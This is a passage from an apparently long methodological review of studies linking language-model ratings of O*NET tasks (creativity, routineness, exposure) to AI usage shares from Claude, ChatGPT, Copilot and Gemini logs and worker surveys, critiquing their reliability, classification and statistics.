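They then compared tasks from the 1977 edition of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles with tasks from O*NET in 2018. Routine tasks fell from 50% of the total to 32%. About two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared were routine, compared with 17% of the new tasks. These shares are based on the number of task descriptions and don't account for how much time each task takes.

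Bouquet and Sheffi adapted this protocol to produce the labels of routine work that they compared with older occupation scores. They used Gemini 3 Flash, added the job title to each task description, and split interpersonal work into a cognitive class, such as negotiation, and a manual one, such as hairdressing. They report telling the model to judge tasks as people would have understood them before personal computers and modern robots, but the prompt printed in their appendix contains no such instruction. Without it, a model may label a task as routine because it has read that software now does it, which the instruction was meant to prevent.

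Their labels had an average correlation of about 0.61 with the older scores, but the match was poor for routine cognitive work. Bouquet and Sheffi suggest this is because business software has changed office work more than it has changed most manual work, so the older scores describe office jobs less well.

### Would another rater agree?

A score is more believable if a second rating of the same task gives a similar result. Most of the evidence on this concerns ratings of what AI can do, and the simplest test is to run the same model twice. In *The Delegation Divide* (2026), two of Anthropic's Claude models rated how far workers could delegate tasks to AI agents. When each model rated 100 tasks a second time, agreement between its two sets of ratings was 0.97 for the larger model and 0.88 for the smaller one, where 1 is a perfect match. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*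 (2025) reports correlations between 0.83 and 0.98 for a second run on 1,000 tasks.

High agreement of this kind shows that chance plays a small part in the ratings, but they could still be wrong, since a model can repeat the same mistake. One would also expect high agreement from Gemini at a temperature of 0, because that setting removes most of the randomness.

The conditions under which a model rates tasks matter more. A pilot for *The Delegation Divide* compared rating 25 tasks in one request with rating each task on its own. Agreement between the two methods was only 0.60 for the larger model and 0.56 for the smaller, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The study had set a minimum of 0.80, so it switched to one task per request. Default instructions that described the model as a coding agent also raised the average rating from 1.33 to 1.64. Agarwal and colleagues do not say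 whether Gemini rated its thousands of tasks one at a time or in batches.

The wording of the question also affects the score. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) had language models rate how far AI could augment a task, and tested four versions of the question on 329 tasks. Rankings from the basic version had a correlation of 0.77 with those from a version about productivity gains, but only 0.45 with those from a version about how the task's value would change. Differences between tasks accounted for 14% of the variation in the ratings, wording for 22%, and noise for the remaining 64%. The paper describes the rankings as "highly consistent", which overstates a correlation of 0.45, although it also finds that rankings of whole occupations are more consistent.

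In the same study, the ratings of two Claude models had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, but their correlations with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, were 0.41 and 0.31. Much of the agreement within the Claude family may therefore reflect shared training. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) compared ratings of how well AI could learn each task through trial and error, and found correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between newer models from three developers. The two studies differed in both models and questions, so it is unclear which explains the higher agreement.

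### Exposure ratings that change with the model

The best-known case of disagreement involves a rubric that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. A rater gives a task a score of 1 if a language model alone could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 if even that would not be enough.

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 apply this rubric to the same O*NET tasks. Pairs of models gave the same label to between 57% and 73% of tasks, and the average score ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 across models. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them much lower. In one analysis of US counties, an estimated effect of exposure was significantly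 negative with one model's scores and positive but statistically insignificant with another's.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, November 2026) used seven openly available models to rate 18,796 O*NET tasks. On the sample used to combine the ratings, the models' average scores ranged from 0.205 to 0.369. Giving the models news articles, research abstracts and facts about the workplace, along with instructions to break each task into steps, lowered the average score from 0.465 to 0.311. It hardly changed how closely the index's ranking of occupations matched their actual use of Claude (the rank correlation was 0.69 without these additions and 0.70 with them).

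The weight given to tasks that would need extra software mattered even more. Mouchel and colleagues used the original GPT-4 ratings from 2023 to count US workers in occupations with an exposure score above 0.5. With the same ratings, the count was 5.5 million when tasks needing extra software had no weight and 74.1 million when they had full weight.

Scores for single occupations can also change a lot while the overall ranking stays similar. Mouchel and colleagues combined their seven models into one index, giving more weight to models whose ratings matched Claude use. The index's ranking of occupations correlated at 0.91 with the 2023 ranking, but the score for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89 and the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. They collected only one rating per model for each task, so they could not measure how much a model's ratings vary between runs,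 and they did not check the labels against human judgement.

### What this means for creativity ratings

Yin et al. and Mouchel et al. tested exposure ratings, not ratings of creativity, cognitive demand or routineness, so their results may not apply to those ratings. To rate exposure, a model has to estimate what AI can do, and models trained at different times may have very different information about that. To rate creativity, a model judges whether a task calls for original ideas mainly from the task description, which is the same for every model, so these ratings could well be more stable. The exception is "susceptibility to automation", which is close to an exposure rating.

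Differences between models in their average scores would not affect the results of Agarwal and colleagues. If another model scored every task two points lower on Creativity, the ranks and rank correlations would be the same. Ranking the tasks in a different order would affect the results, and the low correlations between some models show that this can happen.

Random errors in the order of tasks usually make a correlation look weaker than it is. Suppose the true correlation between creativity and AI use were 0.25, and two independent sets of creativity ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with each other. A study using one of those sets would be expected to find a correlation of 0.25 × √0.64, or 0.20. The links that Agarwal and colleagues found could therefore be underestimates.

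That holds only if the errors are unrelated to AI use. Yin and colleagues found that the errors in exposure scores are *non-classical*, meaning not simply random noise, and such errors can bias an estimate in either direction or even reverse its sign. Creativity ratings could have a similar flaw. Gemini's training text probably includes many accounts of people using chatbots to brainstorm and write. If these made it rate such tasks as more creative than a person would, part of the correlation between creativity and use would come from Gemini's bias. Scoring the tasks again with a second model would not settle this, because other models have learned from much of the same text. Ratings by people who do the work would be a better test.

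## How use is measured for each task

To relate task scores to use, researchers need to measure how much people use AI for each task. AI companies can do this by sorting conversation records by task, and survey researchers can do it by asking workers. Company records show exactly what users typed but usually not what job they do, while surveys record people's jobs but rely on them to report their own use accurately.

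### From a conversation to a task

Agarwal and colleagues measured use by shares of Claude conversations. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, explained how Anthropic calculates such shares. They took one million conversations from the week of 16 to 23 December 2024, all from the free and Pro versions that individuals use, and left out business customers. An Anthropic tool called Clio then had Claude do the sorting, so that the researchers could work with totals instead of reading people's conversations. The procedure has four steps:

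1. A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers yes or no to the question of whether it possibly involves an occupational task. Conversations that get a "no" drop out.
2. Claude looks for the O*NET task that fits best. The full list of task statements is too long for one prompt, so Anthropic first arranged them in a tree with 12 broad headings, 474 narrower ones and the individual tasks below those. Claude picks a broad heading, then a narrower one, then a task. A conversation about gene data might go from scientific research to genetic research and bioinformatics, and from there to the task of analysing large molecular datasets.
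3. Each conversation adds one to the count for its task. Handa and colleagues also tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation, and the results were similar.
4. Anthropic drops any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts, which protects privacy and removes some noise.

Handa and colleagues found that about 23% of the conversations that passed the screening question had nothing to do with the user's work, and 5–10% were coursework. A conversation in which someone plans their own meals also counts toward dietitians' tasks. A task's use share therefore measures how often people bring that kind of problem to Claude, whatever their occupation.

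The researchers tested the matching by checking 150 conversations by hand. They judged the broad heading acceptable in 95.3% of cases, the narrower heading in 91.3% and the final task in 86%. Given the sample size, the true figure for the final task is plausibly between about 80% and 91%. "Acceptable" is a lenient standard when several O*NET tasks resemble each other. The conversations also came from users who had sent Anthropic feedback, who may not be typical.

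The cut-off in the last step, 15 conversations in a million, is 0.0015%. The typical task in Agarwal and colleagues' data has 0.006% of conversations, or about 60 in a sample of a million. Another week's sample could easily have 45 or 75 by chance, so the order of tasks in the middle of the list is partly luck. Tasks below the cut-off are left out of the published shares. Unless a researcher adds them back as zeros, a correlation between task scores and those shares only compares heavily used tasks with lightly used ones, and can't show why people rarely or never use Claude for the rest.

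### What counts as a chat

Other companies count differently. According to Bick and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) treats each user message as a separate chat and gives the classifier the previous ten messages as context. *Where can AI be used?* (2026), which compares the companies' methods, reports that GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, matches each message to the best fit among O*NET's 332 Intermediate Work Activities (IWAs), a much shorter list than Anthropic's. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) similarly classifies messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Its prompt has a model decide whether the last message is part of someone's work. For example, a request to rewrite a complaint to human resources counts as work, but a question about whether ice helps with pimples does not.

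If someone asks for a report and then sends nine corrections, the exchange is one data point under Anthropic's method and ten under OpenAI's. Several of those ten, such as a request to shorten the second paragraph, look like editing on their own, although the person's task is to prepare a report.

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, used US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. It measured use in a random sample of about 100,000 conversations and success in another 100,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For each conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote two short descriptions, one of the user's goal and one of what the chatbot did. If a mechanic asks what an error code means, the user's goal is to diagnose a machine, while the chatbot's action is to explain technical information. A second program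 ranked all 332 activities by their similarity to each description. GPT-4o then went down the list in batches of 20, deciding whether each activity matched, so one conversation could count toward several activities.

The average conversation matched about three activities on the user's side and six on the chatbot's. To calculate use shares, Tomlinson and colleagues split each conversation equally among its matches, so a conversation with three user goals counts as a third of a conversation for each. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) applied nearly the same procedure to Microsoft's chatbot for businesses and found only 1.68 user goals per conversation.

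Tomlinson and colleagues also tested how well the model agreed with people. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two human annotators scored about 0.51 with each other, and the model scored about 0.40 with the humans. The boundaries between activities are so unclear that even careful people often disagree about where a conversation belongs. Raw agreement was well above 90%, but this overstates how well they agreed, because nearly all of the 332 answers for any conversation are "no".

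*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) had the largest sample, with 14.65 million interactions from 6 to 19 April 2026. About a third came from the Gemini app, a third from the AI Mode of Google's search engine, and a third from the interface programmers use to send requests to Gemini. After software had removed personal details, a model separated work from everything else. Over 86% of the conversations in the app and AI Mode were not about work, and the study covered these in a separate analysis of household activities, so someone planning their own meals would not count towards dietitians' tasks.

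Google also differs by grouping conversations before matching them to tasks. A model summarises each conversation, a program clusters similar summaries, and the model assigns an occupation and task to each cluster as a whole. One wrong label therefore misplaces every interaction in the cluster. Google discards clusters with fewer than ten users. The final data contain about 550,000 clusters, averaging roughly 27 interactions each.

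| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chat is | A whole conversation | One message from the user | A whole conversation | A whole conversation, or one request through the programming interface |
| Size of sample | 1 million | About 1 million | About 100,000 | 14.65 million |
| Matched to | One O*NET task | One of 332 activities | Every activity that fits, with the weight split | One O*NET task per cluster |

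Iscenko and colleagues counted a request through the programming interface as equivalent to a conversation in the app, so a program that sends fifty requests to finish one piece of code would count fifty times. They acknowledge that the two may differ in important ways. They also counted a task as used only if at least 25 people had brought it to Gemini, and about 20% of O*NET tasks met that threshold. By this measure, about 30% of occupations had use in at least a quarter of their tasks, compared with 36% in Anthropic's much smaller and earlier sample. The gap probably reflects the thresholds and methods more than any difference in how people work.

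### Asking workers

Bick and colleagues avoid guessing people's occupations by first asking workers what their job is. Their Real-Time Population Survey then uses the occupation to choose which of O*NET's 2,040 Detailed Work Activities (DWAs) to ask about, because asking everyone about all of them would be impossible. Respondents type in their job title, and about 40% pick one from a list of suggestions that covers more than 40,000 titles. For the others, a program offers the five most likely occupations, and the researchers drop the roughly 4% of employed respondents who reject all five.

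Bick and colleagues rated the importance of each detailed work activity (DWA) by averaging O*NET's importance ratings for the task statements that belong to it. They showed each respondent the ten most important DWAs for their occupation and asked which ones they personally perform. Respondents who use generative AI at work then marked which of these they regularly use it for. If 150 respondents say they prepare research reports and 90 of them say they regularly use generative AI for it, the activity's adoption rate is 60%.

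The task questions ran in four waves of the survey between August 2025 and May 2026, each with about 5,000 respondents. Respondents come from an online panel of about 15 million people who take surveys for small payments. The panel is not a random sample of Americans, so the researchers weight the answers to match official statistics on age, sex, education, income, occupation and other characteristics. Weighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits, and there seems a real risk that people who answer online surveys like new software more than other people do. However, the survey's estimate of ChatGPT use is close to one from a survey that recruited people from randomly selected addresses and included households without internet access.

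The ten-item limit leaves out some work. Respondents tick 4.7 activities on average, but 6.7% tick all ten and may well do others that they never saw. Still, Bick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between each activity's share of all the work in their data and its share in O*NET's full lists. The survey also misses AI that people do not notice, such as automatic writing suggestions, so its adoption rates are a lower bound. It records the same tick whether a person uses AI for an hour a day or ten minutes a week.

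Small samples can make the rates for individual activities imprecise. Bick and colleagues report a rate for any activity with at least 20 answers, and a rate of 50% based on 20 people has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. The rates are steadier taken together. Across the 332 broader activities, adoption rates in one wave had correlations of 0.73 to 0.76 with those in the others.

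### From adoption rates to use shares

Bick and colleagues set out how the survey's adoption rates relate to the use shares in chat logs. Count every combination of a worker and a task that the worker does as one worker–task pair, so that someone with five tasks contributes five pairs. For a task *t*, three quantities determine how many chats it generates:

- ω_t, the task's prevalence, or its share of all pairs
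- a_t, its adoption rate, the share of those pairs in which the worker uses AI
- n_t, the number of chats that each use takes

Multiplying them gives the chats that task *t* generates for every pair in the economy. Dividing by C, the same product added up over all tasks, gives the use share:

c_t = (ω_t × a_t × n_t) ÷ C

Suppose there are only two tasks. Scheduling makes up 90% of pairs and has an adoption rate of 10%, and editing makes up 10% of pairs and has an adoption rate of 50%. If each use takes one chat, scheduling generates 0.09 chats per pair and editing generates 0.05. Scheduling then has 64% of all chats, even though people are five times as likely to use AI for editing. If each use for editing instead takes four chats, because people ask for several revisions, editing generates 0.20 chats per pair. Its use share rises from 36% to 69%, even though adoption rates stay the same.

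The finding by Agarwal and colleagues is about shares of use, so any of the three quantities could explain it. People may be more inclined to use AI for creative tasks, or creative tasks may take more rounds of conversation. Handa and colleagues found some evidence against the second explanation. When they counted user accounts instead of conversations, the distribution across broad occupational groups barely changed. This does not rule out differences between individual tasks within a group.

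If every use took the same number of chats, n_t would cancel out, and the use share would be the task's prevalence times its adoption rate, divided by the average adoption rate. Bick and colleagues calculate the survey's own use shares this way, which lets them set the survey beside the companies' data. These are the activities with the largest share in each source:

| Activity | Prevalence | Adoption rate | Prevalence × adoption | Use share, survey | Use share, OpenAI | Use share, Anthropic | Use share, Microsoft |
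|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures | 43.0% | 33.5% | 14.4% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Design computer or information systems or applications | 11.5% | 51.9% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| Gather information from physical or electronic sources | 6.6% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% |
| Edit written materials or documents | 2.4% | 45.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% |

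Prevalence here is the percentage of workers whose occupation includes the activity in O*NET, which only approximates ω_t. The survey's use shares come from the activities that respondents saw and said they performed, so they are not exactly proportional to the products in the fourth column, but the order is the same.

By these figures, directing operations should generate about 13 times as many chats as editing (14.4 ÷ 1.1) if each use takes one chat. In OpenAI's data, editing has 15.1% of chats and directing operations has less than 0.05% (shown as 0.0%), so editing has at least 300 times as many. For chats per use alone to explain this, each use of AI for editing would have to take about 4,000 times as many chats as each use for directing operations. That is not believable, so something else must contribute to the gap.

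### Generic labels

Bick and colleagues think that much of the gap comes from how classifiers assign chats to activities. O*NET's activity titles often combine what a person does with its purpose in a particular job. In O*NET's terms, an economics professor who asks AI for help analysing data is researching topics in an area of expertise. A classifier using only the text will probably choose an activity about analysing data to find trends, which O*NET doesn't list for economics professors. Similarly, when a manager asks ChatGPT to tidy up a memo about next month's shifts, the survey counts this as directing operations, while the classifier counts it as editing documents.

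The classifier then assigns chats from people in every kind of job to a few plainly worded activities. Only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list editing, but far more people edit things at work. O*NET includes most of that editing under other tasks, such as preparing reports or drafting contracts. The classifier is not exactly wrong to call the manager's request editing, and Bick and colleagues suggest that chat data may fit a list of basic activities better than they fit O*NET.

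Labeling errors are a particular problem for research on task characteristics, because each request gets the scores of the task it is matched to. If Anthropic's classifier matches a memo like the manager's to a task statement that O*NET wrote for professional editors, the memo counts as professional editing and gets that task's creativity or complexity score. Handa and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that a request for a basic omelette recipe does not show culinary expertise. Such errors could make everyday requests look more demanding than they are, and so exaggerate the link between demanding tasks and use by an amount nobody has measured.

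### How far the sources disagree

Bick and colleagues compared use shares across all 332 IWAs for the survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They left out Google, which has not published its data by task. Anthropic's data cover task statements, so the researchers first converted them to IWAs. When a statement appeared in several occupations or belonged to several activities, they divided its share equally. For example, a statement with 1.2% of conversations that appears in two occupations, and links to two activities in each, would add 0.3% to each of the four links.

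| Sources compared | Ordinary correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Survey and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Survey and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.62 |

Bick and colleagues emphasise the ordinary correlations, which are low, ranging from 0.08 to 0.38. The companies' data differ from each other about as much as they differ from the survey. But these correlations mostly reflect the few activities with very large shares, which are where the sources differ most. The ten largest activities account for 46% of chats in Anthropic's data, 53% in OpenAI's and 61% in Microsoft's, compared with 22% of AI use in the survey. A single activity accounts for 50% to 64% of the total squared difference between the survey and each company's data.

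The rank correlations are much higher, especially between companies. The sources agree moderately well on how activities rank by use, but poorly on how much use the leading ones get. This is reassuring for the work of Agarwal and colleagues, who used rank correlations. The agreement between companies is weaker evidence, though, because all three used language models to sort chats without knowing people's jobs, and may share a bias towards generic labels. The survey does not have that bias, and its rank correlations with the companies are lower, between 0.35 and 0.57.

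Grouping similar activities into broader categories partly reconciles the sources, which suggests that some of their disagreement is about fine distinctions between activities. With 37 categories, the survey's ordinary correlation with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's data rises to 0.54. With nine categories, the correlation between OpenAI's and Anthropic's data is 0.94, although a correlation over nine points is weak evidence. Microsoft's data differ greatly from all the others at every level of grouping.

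The sources may disagree partly because they cover different products. Bing Copilot was attached to a search engine, and its largest activity is gathering information. Claude is popular with programmers, and its largest activity is designing computer systems. The data also come from different times. Microsoft's conversations date from 2024, Anthropic's figures were released in March 2025, OpenAI's appeared in February 2026, and the survey ran until May 2026. AI products changed a great deal over those two years, so some of the disagreement may reflect real changes in use.

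### Who uses the platform

Even a perfect classifier would cover only the people who use a particular product. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares the occupations whose tasks appear in Claude conversations with the occupations Americans have. Computing and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment, but 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude match their tasks. For food preparation workers, the figures are 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations. Across occupations, no measure based on a company's chat data had a rank correlation above 0.33 with employment, or above 0.41 with the AI use that workers reported to Bick and colleagues.

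The mix of users also changes. Computing's share of Claude use rose from 28% to 36%, then fell to 32%, over five releases of Anthropic's data, during which the company launched its coding tool, Claude Code. Occupations kept roughly the same order between the first release and the last, fourteen months later (rank correlation 0.85), but 42% of them moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Yin and Ogut think shifts in who used Claude, and for what, are a more likely explanation than changes in what the model could do.

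One study tested how much the choice of usage data matters by estimating how employment changed after 2022 in occupations highly exposed to AI. Its exposure index combines each occupation's share of conversations with ratings of what AI can do. With the earliest consumer data from Claude, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure went with a 0.12 percentage point fall in employment. With the latest data and the same calculation, the fall was 0.22 points. Data from business use of Claude through its API gave an effect in the opposite direction, but it was not statistically significant. Misclassified conversations are unlikely to explain the reversal, since Anthropic uses the same classifier for consumer and business data.

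To correct for this, they divide each occupation's score by its over-representation, which is its share of conversations divided by its share of employment. The most exposed occupations change from statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, with office clerks rising 132 places. The corrected index reduces the estimated effect on employment by 93% with Claude's data and by 42% with Microsoft's.

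But this correction removes too much for anyone who wants to know what people use AI for. An occupation may be rare on Claude because its workers prefer another product or because they don't use AI much. Dividing by over-representation removes both effects. Yin and Ogut acknowledge that, with this correction, an index made only of conversation shares would become a list of employment shares. So the rise of office clerks shows that there are many of them and that raters think AI could do their tasks, but not that they use it.

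Bick and colleagues suggest a narrower adjustment: estimating each task's prevalence from employment data and O*NET, and allowing for it when interpreting chat shares. By their formula, dividing a task's use share by its prevalence leaves the adoption rate times the number of chats per use, which preserves the differences between tasks that researchers want to explain. But the adjustment works only if chats are labeled with the right task. Applying it to OpenAI's figures would mean dividing editing's 15.1% of chats by the 2.4% of workers whose occupations list editing, which would attribute everyone else's editing to that small group.

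## What Claude conversations show about task scores and use

For 3,514 tasks, Agarwal and colleagues combined Anthropic's published data on each task's share of Claude conversations with the scores Gemini gave each task. They asked how concentrated use is, which characteristics go with heavy use, and whether tasks fall into groups that differ in how much people use Claude for them.

### A few tasks take most of the use

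The most-used 5% of tasks, about 176 of them, account for 59% of conversations. They average 0.34% each, about 27 times the average for the other 3,338 tasks. The most-used task accounts for 4.8%. Handa and colleagues describe their most common task as modifying software, for example to correct errors or improve its performance. A quarter of the tasks have 0.003% of conversations or less each, and another quarter have between 0.003% and 0.006%, so the less-used half accounts for less than a tenth of conversations.

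Use is so skewed that the mean is a poor guide to the typical task. The mean share is 0.028%, nearly five times the median, and more than three-quarters of the tasks fall below the mean. Rank correlations handle this skew, but they give the order of the least-used tasks as much weight as the order of the most-used ones. In a sample of a million conversations, the least-used quarter of tasks have only about 15 to 30 conversations each, so the order of these 900 or so tasks is mostly chance.

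### The strongest single links

The table lists the five parameters, out of 35, that Agarwal and colleagues identify as most strongly linked with use. The last column shows the square of each correlation.

| Parameter | Rank correlation with use | Share of rank variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Idea generation | 0.173 | 3.0% |
| Information processing | 0.157 | 2.5% |
| Originality | 0.151 | 2.3% |
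| Predictability of outcomes | −0.135 | 1.8% |
| Frequency of repetition | −0.131 | 1.7% |

None of these correlations is due to chance. With 3,514 tasks, two unrelated rankings would usually have a correlation within about 0.03 of zero. But the same margin applies to comparisons between the parameters, and the correlation for idea generation is only 0.016 higher than for information processing, so the data do not settle which of the two is more closely related to use.

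The links are also weak. The correlation between how much idea generation a task needs and how much people use Claude for it is 0.173. If the two rankings are related as in a bivariate normal distribution, about 56% of the tasks in the upper half for idea generation are also in the upper half for use, compared with 44% of those in the lower half.

The correlation is weak partly because chance affects how little-used tasks are ranked. But even if half the variation in use ranks were noise, the underlying correlation would be about 0.24 (0.173 ÷ √0.5), which would account for 6% of the variation.

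Agarwal and colleagues also compared the most-used tenth of tasks with the least-used tenth. The most-used tasks scored higher on cognitive demand, complexity, creativity and decision-making, and much lower on routineness. This matches the direction of the correlations, although the "least-used" tasks are only those that barely appeared in the data.

All five social intelligence parameters had correlations with use that were close to zero and statistically insignificant. Agarwal and colleagues infer that empathy, negotiation and leadership remain a human advantage, but these correlations are weak evidence for that. Advising a client on a financial plan, for example, includes an analysis that Claude can help with and a conversation that it usually has no part in. If people use Claude a lot for the analysis and hardly at all for the conversation, the two effects can cancel out. A task that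 consists only of the conversation will probably never appear in the data.

### How many findings are there?

The headline finding concerns four characteristics: high creativity, high complexity, high cognitive demand and low routineness. But Gemini's scores for them overlap. The correlation between cognitive demand and routineness, for example, is −0.61 or stronger. Finding out whether routineness matters on its own would require comparing tasks that are equally demanding but differ in how routine they are. A regression with all seven scores would do this, but Agarwal and colleagues do not report one.

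A *partial correlation* gives an idea of how much difference it could make. It estimates the link between x and y among cases with the same value of a third variable, z:

r(x,y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) ÷ √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

The study's text does not report correlations between use and the seven combined scores, so this estimate substitutes the predictability figure (−0.135) for routineness and the information-processing figure (0.157) for cognitive demand, with −0.61 as the correlation between the two. Holding cognitive demand fixed, the partial correlation between routineness and use is (−0.135 + 0.61 × 0.157) / 0.78, or about −0.05. That is about a third of the original correlation and explains about a quarter of one percent of the variation. Cognitive demand keeps a correlation of about 0.10 with use when routineness is held fixed.

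These inputs are stand-ins, and the real figures could favour routineness instead. But the scores are so closely correlated that lower use of Claude for routine tasks and higher use for demanding ones may be largely the same finding, and the correlations alone cannot distinguish the two. This matters for any comparison with the 2003 theory of computerisation, which is specifically about routineness.

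### Three groups of tasks

Because the scores overlap, Agarwal and colleagues also looked at how they combine. They first reduced the seven scores to two components, so that each task became a point on a flat map. They then ran K-means clustering. The method places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each task to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its tasks, and repeats until nothing changes. They chose three centres and named the resulting groups:

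| Average score (1–10) | Dynamic Problem Solving | Procedural & Analytical Work | Standardized Operational Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 2,100 | 1,017 | 397 |
| Routine | 3.36 | 5.80 | 7.08 |
| Cognitive | 8.53 | 7.52 | 4.60 |
| Social intelligence | 7.13 | 4.51 | 3.10 |
| Domain knowledge | 8.20 | 7.62 | 5.30 |
| Complexity | 8.43 | 7.16 | 4.29 |
| Creativity | 6.43 | 3.39 | 1.53 |
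| Decision making | 8.25 | 7.08 | 4.12 |

From left to right, routineness rises and every other score falls, so the three groups nearly form a single scale from demanding to simple. The two larger groups differ most on creativity (3.0 points), social intelligence (2.6) and routineness (2.4). They differ by only one point on cognitive demand, so the middle group consists of work that takes thought but little creativity. Only the standardised group has low cognitive scores, and it would probably include a clerk's task of adding up the lines in advertisements.

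Agarwal and colleagues report two statistics on how distinct the groups are. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, compares how close each task is to its own group with how close it is to the next nearest. The score was 0.458, which is moderate, and dividing the tasks into more groups lowered it. MANOVA, a significance test, checks whether groups differ on several measures at once. Its statistic, Wilks' Λ, is roughly the share of variation left inside the groups, so a small value means that the groups are far apart. Agarwal and colleagues got 0.112, with a probability below 0.001 of seeing such a difference by chance, and took this as confirmation that the groups are distinct.

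The test was bound to find that the groups differ, because it used the same scores that had formed them. K-means puts similar tasks together, so the groups will differ on those scores even if there are no natural groups. For example, if scores spread evenly between 1 and 10 are cut into three equal ranges, each range has a third of the full width. Variance is proportional to the square of the width, so the variance left within the ranges is (1/3)², or 0.111, of the total. This example uses one score instead of seven, but it shows how a value like 0.112 can arise where there are no gaps between groups.

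The three groups are still a convenient way to describe the list, whether or not they differ in use. Testing for that difference would have been fair, because use played no part in forming the groups. Agarwal and colleagues say in their methods that they will run this test, but the result they report is for the seven characteristics, not the groups.

### What the group averages can mean

Agarwal and colleagues report an average use share of 3.31% for problem-solving tasks and 2.45% for procedural tasks, and say only that standardised tasks have the lowest average. These figures cannot be shares per task, because they would add up to 6,951% of all conversations across the 2,100 problem-solving tasks and 2,492% across the 1,017 procedural tasks.

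Dividing both figures by 100 makes them fit. The usage data are already in percentages, so the likeliest slip is that somebody converted them to percentages a second time. The study's own overall average, 0.028%, allows a check:

| Group | Tasks | Average share, re-read | Total share (tasks × average) | Share of all tasks | Share of all use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Problem Solving | 2,100 | 0.0331% | 69.5% | 60% | about 70% |
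| Procedural & Analytical Work | 1,017 | 0.0245% | 24.9% | 29% | about 25% |
| Standardized Operational Tasks | 397 | 0.010% (inferred) | 4.0% (inferred) | 11% | about 4% |
| All tasks | 3,514 | 0.028% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |

The last group's figures come from subtraction. The 3,514 tasks average 0.028% each, or 98.4% in total. The first two groups account for 94.4%, which leaves 4.0% for the 397 standardised tasks, or about 0.010% each. Because the overall average has only two significant digits, the last group's true total could be anywhere from about 2% to 6%.

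On this reading, a problem-solving task has on average about a third more conversations than a procedural one and about three times as many as a standardised one. Agarwal and colleagues say that use "varies dramatically" across the groups. That fairly describes the gap between standardised tasks and the rest, but not the gap between problem-solving and procedural tasks, which together make up almost 90% of the tasks.

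That difference may not even be reliable, because shares vary so much from task to task (their standard deviation is 0.14 percentage points). The gap between the two larger groups is 0.0086 points, with a standard error of about 0.0054. That makes it about 1.6 standard errors wide, below the usual threshold of two, though the calculation is rough because it assumes the same spread in both groups. The result also depends heavily on one software task that has 4.8% of use. Removing it would lower the problem-solving average to 0.0308% if the task belongs to that group, or the procedural average to 0.0198% if it belongs there instead.

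Agarwal and colleagues call the pattern of use "spiky". They found that in all three groups the median task gets far less use than the average. A typical problem-solving task gets very few conversations, and a small number of heavily used tasks raises that group's average.

They also conclude that a combination of characteristics predicts use better than any single one. The group averages do not support this. A task's group accounts for only about 0.3% of the variation in use shares, by the method the report used for adoption rates in its first section. The 3% for idea generation is based on ranks, where a few very large tasks matter less, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. A fair comparison would put both predictors on the same scale, which the study does not do.

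### The tasks that are missing

Because Anthropic's privacy cut-off removes little-used tasks, the study covers only about 18% of the 19,530 task statements in Anthropic's list. It is hard to say what adding the other 16,000 would do. Handa and colleagues give some examples of tasks that fell short of the cut-off:

- Physical therapists' hands-on treatment did not appear, while their research and patient education did.
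- Marketing managers' trade show coordination did not appear, while their market research and strategy did.
- Foreign language teachers' record-keeping and their grant proposals both failed to appear, while planning course content did.

The record-keeping fits the headline finding and the grant proposals go against it. The hands-on treatment does neither, because none of the seven characteristics measures physical work. Many of the missing tasks are manual and uncreative, so adding them all as zeros would probably make the link between creativity and use look stronger. Much of that increase would reflect the difference between desk work and physical work, which the creativity score isn't meant to measure. Leaving these tasks out avoids that confusion but means the finding covers fewer kinds of work.

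### How common each task is

A task's use share depends on how many people do it as well as on how inclined they are to use AI for it, and Agarwal and colleagues do not adjust for the number of people. Routine office tasks probably belong mostly to large occupations. If so, the adjustment would strengthen their finding, because a task that millions of people do must have a very low adoption rate if its use share is tiny.

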